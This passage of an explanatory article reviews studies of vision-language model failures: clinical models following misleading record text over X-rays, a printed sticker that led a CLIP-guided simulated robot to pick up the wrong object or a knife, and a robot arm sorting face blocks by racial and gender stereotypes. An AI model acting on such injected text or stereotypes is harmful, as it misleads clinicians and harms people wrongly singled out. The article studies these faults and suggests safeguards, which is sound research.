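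When asked to reason step by step, MedGemma 4B chose the denial 122 times instead of 153, and Qwen's count fell to 57. Fang and colleagues also wrote a rule that replaces "no consolidation" with "consolidation" when the question asks what is present, which raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy from 31.5% to 96.6%. This increase is weak evidence of clinical usefulness, because the correct answer in the test is always the finding that appears with its denial, so a program could score 100% without the X-ray.

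### Reports that override the X-ray

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models a chest X-ray with text from the patient's record and asked whether the X-ray was normal. They then replaced the text with text from the record of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

| Model | Matching text | Opposite text | Text only | X-ray only |
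|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 50% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% | 81% | – |

When the text pointed to the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly 17%, which is what a model would score if it ignored the X-ray and read the text with 83% accuracy. Replacing the X-ray instead of the text barely changed accuracy. This doesn't show robustness, because the correct answer was still the original patient's diagnosis, and the model still had that patient's text.

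Following the text can be sensible on ordinary records. If the text is right 83% of the time and the model's reading of the X-ray 67% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when the two disagree, the text is right about 71% of the time. The test also favours text, because software extracted the dataset's diagnostic labels from radiologists' reports. But a hospital that wants a second opinion on an X-ray gains little from a model that repeats the record, and following the text is dangerous if the record contains another patient's report.

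The newer closed models were much better at ignoring irrelevant text. With five made-up reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of six open models, found that misleading notes also overrode eye scans in glaucoma diagnosis and that the models were often overconfident in their wrong answers.

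As with the negated options, changing the text does not change the image encoder's output, so the reversal happens later in the model. A weak encoder could still be part of why a model learns to rely more on text. Given only the X-ray, Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA 1.5 did no better than guessing. A linear probe on their encoders' outputs for the same X-rays would help show whether the information was missing from those outputs or present but unused. A hospital could run the model on the X-ray alone, then again with the record, and flag any case where the answer changes.

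### A printed word in the robot's path

In a robot, a wrong match can lead to a physical action. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested this in a simulated home where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it. They placed a sticker with the object's name closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself. In 40 of 59 trials (68%), the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker but in three trials a knife in front of it.

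The robot treated an object as its target if CLIP gave it a similarity score of at least 0.28. In trials without stickers, the correct objects scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. The stickers scored in the same range as the correct objects, so raising the threshold would have excluded both. The robot also stored each match in a map of the home and didn't check it again. In several trials, it explored elsewhere and then returned to the sticker because of the stored label.

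Iranmanesh and Liu had added CLIP to the robot themselves. They say that its original object detector isn't vulnerable to printed words, so the 68% doesn't apply to the unmodified robot. But they also misled EmbCLIP, a navigation system that other researchers had built with CLIP. The 59 trials were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot could complete the task, or everything except the final placement, without a sticker. In their modified robot, a high CLIP score overrode the original detector's label. Requiring CLIP and the detector to agree, and checking again before picking anything up, would probably prevent some of these errors.

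### Faces on blocks

An earlier experiment showed that a robot can also act on CLIP's social associations. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published system that used CLIP to control a robot arm. In 1.3 million simulated trials, they put two blocks with photographs of faces in front of the arm and gave commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box".

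The robot chose Black men about 10% more often for "criminal block" than for "person block", and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor block". It was less likely to choose women for "doctor block". Across all commands, it packed blocks with men's faces in roughly 50% of trials and blocks with women's faces in roughly 40%. These differences are not tiny, although with so many trials even tiny ones would be statistically significant.

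The robot's training covered ten tasks with objects, so its associations between faces and occupations probably came from CLIP. Hundt and colleagues didn't count any choice of a face as correct, since a photograph doesn't show whether someone is a criminal or a doctor. They argue that the robot should have refused, but it left both blocks alone in only a third of trials. A rule that makes the robot do nothing when all scores are low might help with some commands, but it wouldn't help when a stereotype produces a high score. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) extended a similar audit to robots controlled by language models, with tasks such as choosing which facial expression to show a person.

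### OpenAI's restrictions and searches of camera footage

In its original model card for CLIP, which Hundt and colleagues quote, OpenAI put "any deployed use case of the model" out of scope, commercial or not. It also advised against undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained environment, without thorough testing in that setting with a fixed set of classes, because CLIP's performance varies greatly with the choice of classes. In OpenAI's face test, adding the label "child" had changed the results substantially.

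Free-text search of surveillance footage can't be limited to a fixed set of classes, because an operator can type anything. While "red jacket" describes something visible, "suspicious person" doesn't, so the ranking for it would depend on appearance and setting, as it does when an encoder searches portraits for a surgeon. The search also returns its best matches even if the person isn't in the footage. If an operator looks at the top 100 people and only one is the right person, the other 99 may wrongly come under suspicion.

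An audit of such a system would therefore need the encoder's name and version, the queries operators type, and a record of what they do with the results. Testing a few clothing descriptions would reveal little about how the system handles words such as "suspicious".

### Filters that shape the next model

An encoder can also pass on its faults by selecting another model's training data. The developers of LAION-400M used CLIP to choose which image-text pairs from the web to include. An audit by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, quoted by Hundt and colleagues, found that the resulting dataset still contained pornography, ethnic slurs and harmful stereotypes. An offensive caption can pass the filter if CLIP has learned to associate its words with that kind of image.

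The CommonPool models seem to have inherited CLIP's vulnerability to misleading text in images because their training data was filtered by CLIP score. Social bias could spread in the same way if CLIP gives lower scores to accurate captions about some groups. As an invented example, suppose scores average 0.28 for pairs about one group and 0.30 for all other pairs, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold of 0.30 would keep 50% of the other pairs but only 31% of that group's. If the group made up 20% of the data before filtering, it would make up about 13% afterwards.

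Developers can check for this by comparing each group's share of the data before and after filtering, and by having people judge whether the rejected captions were accurate. They should do this before training, because the new model will have fewer examples of the under-represented group to learn from. If it then scores that group's captions even lower, using it as the next filter will remove still more of them.
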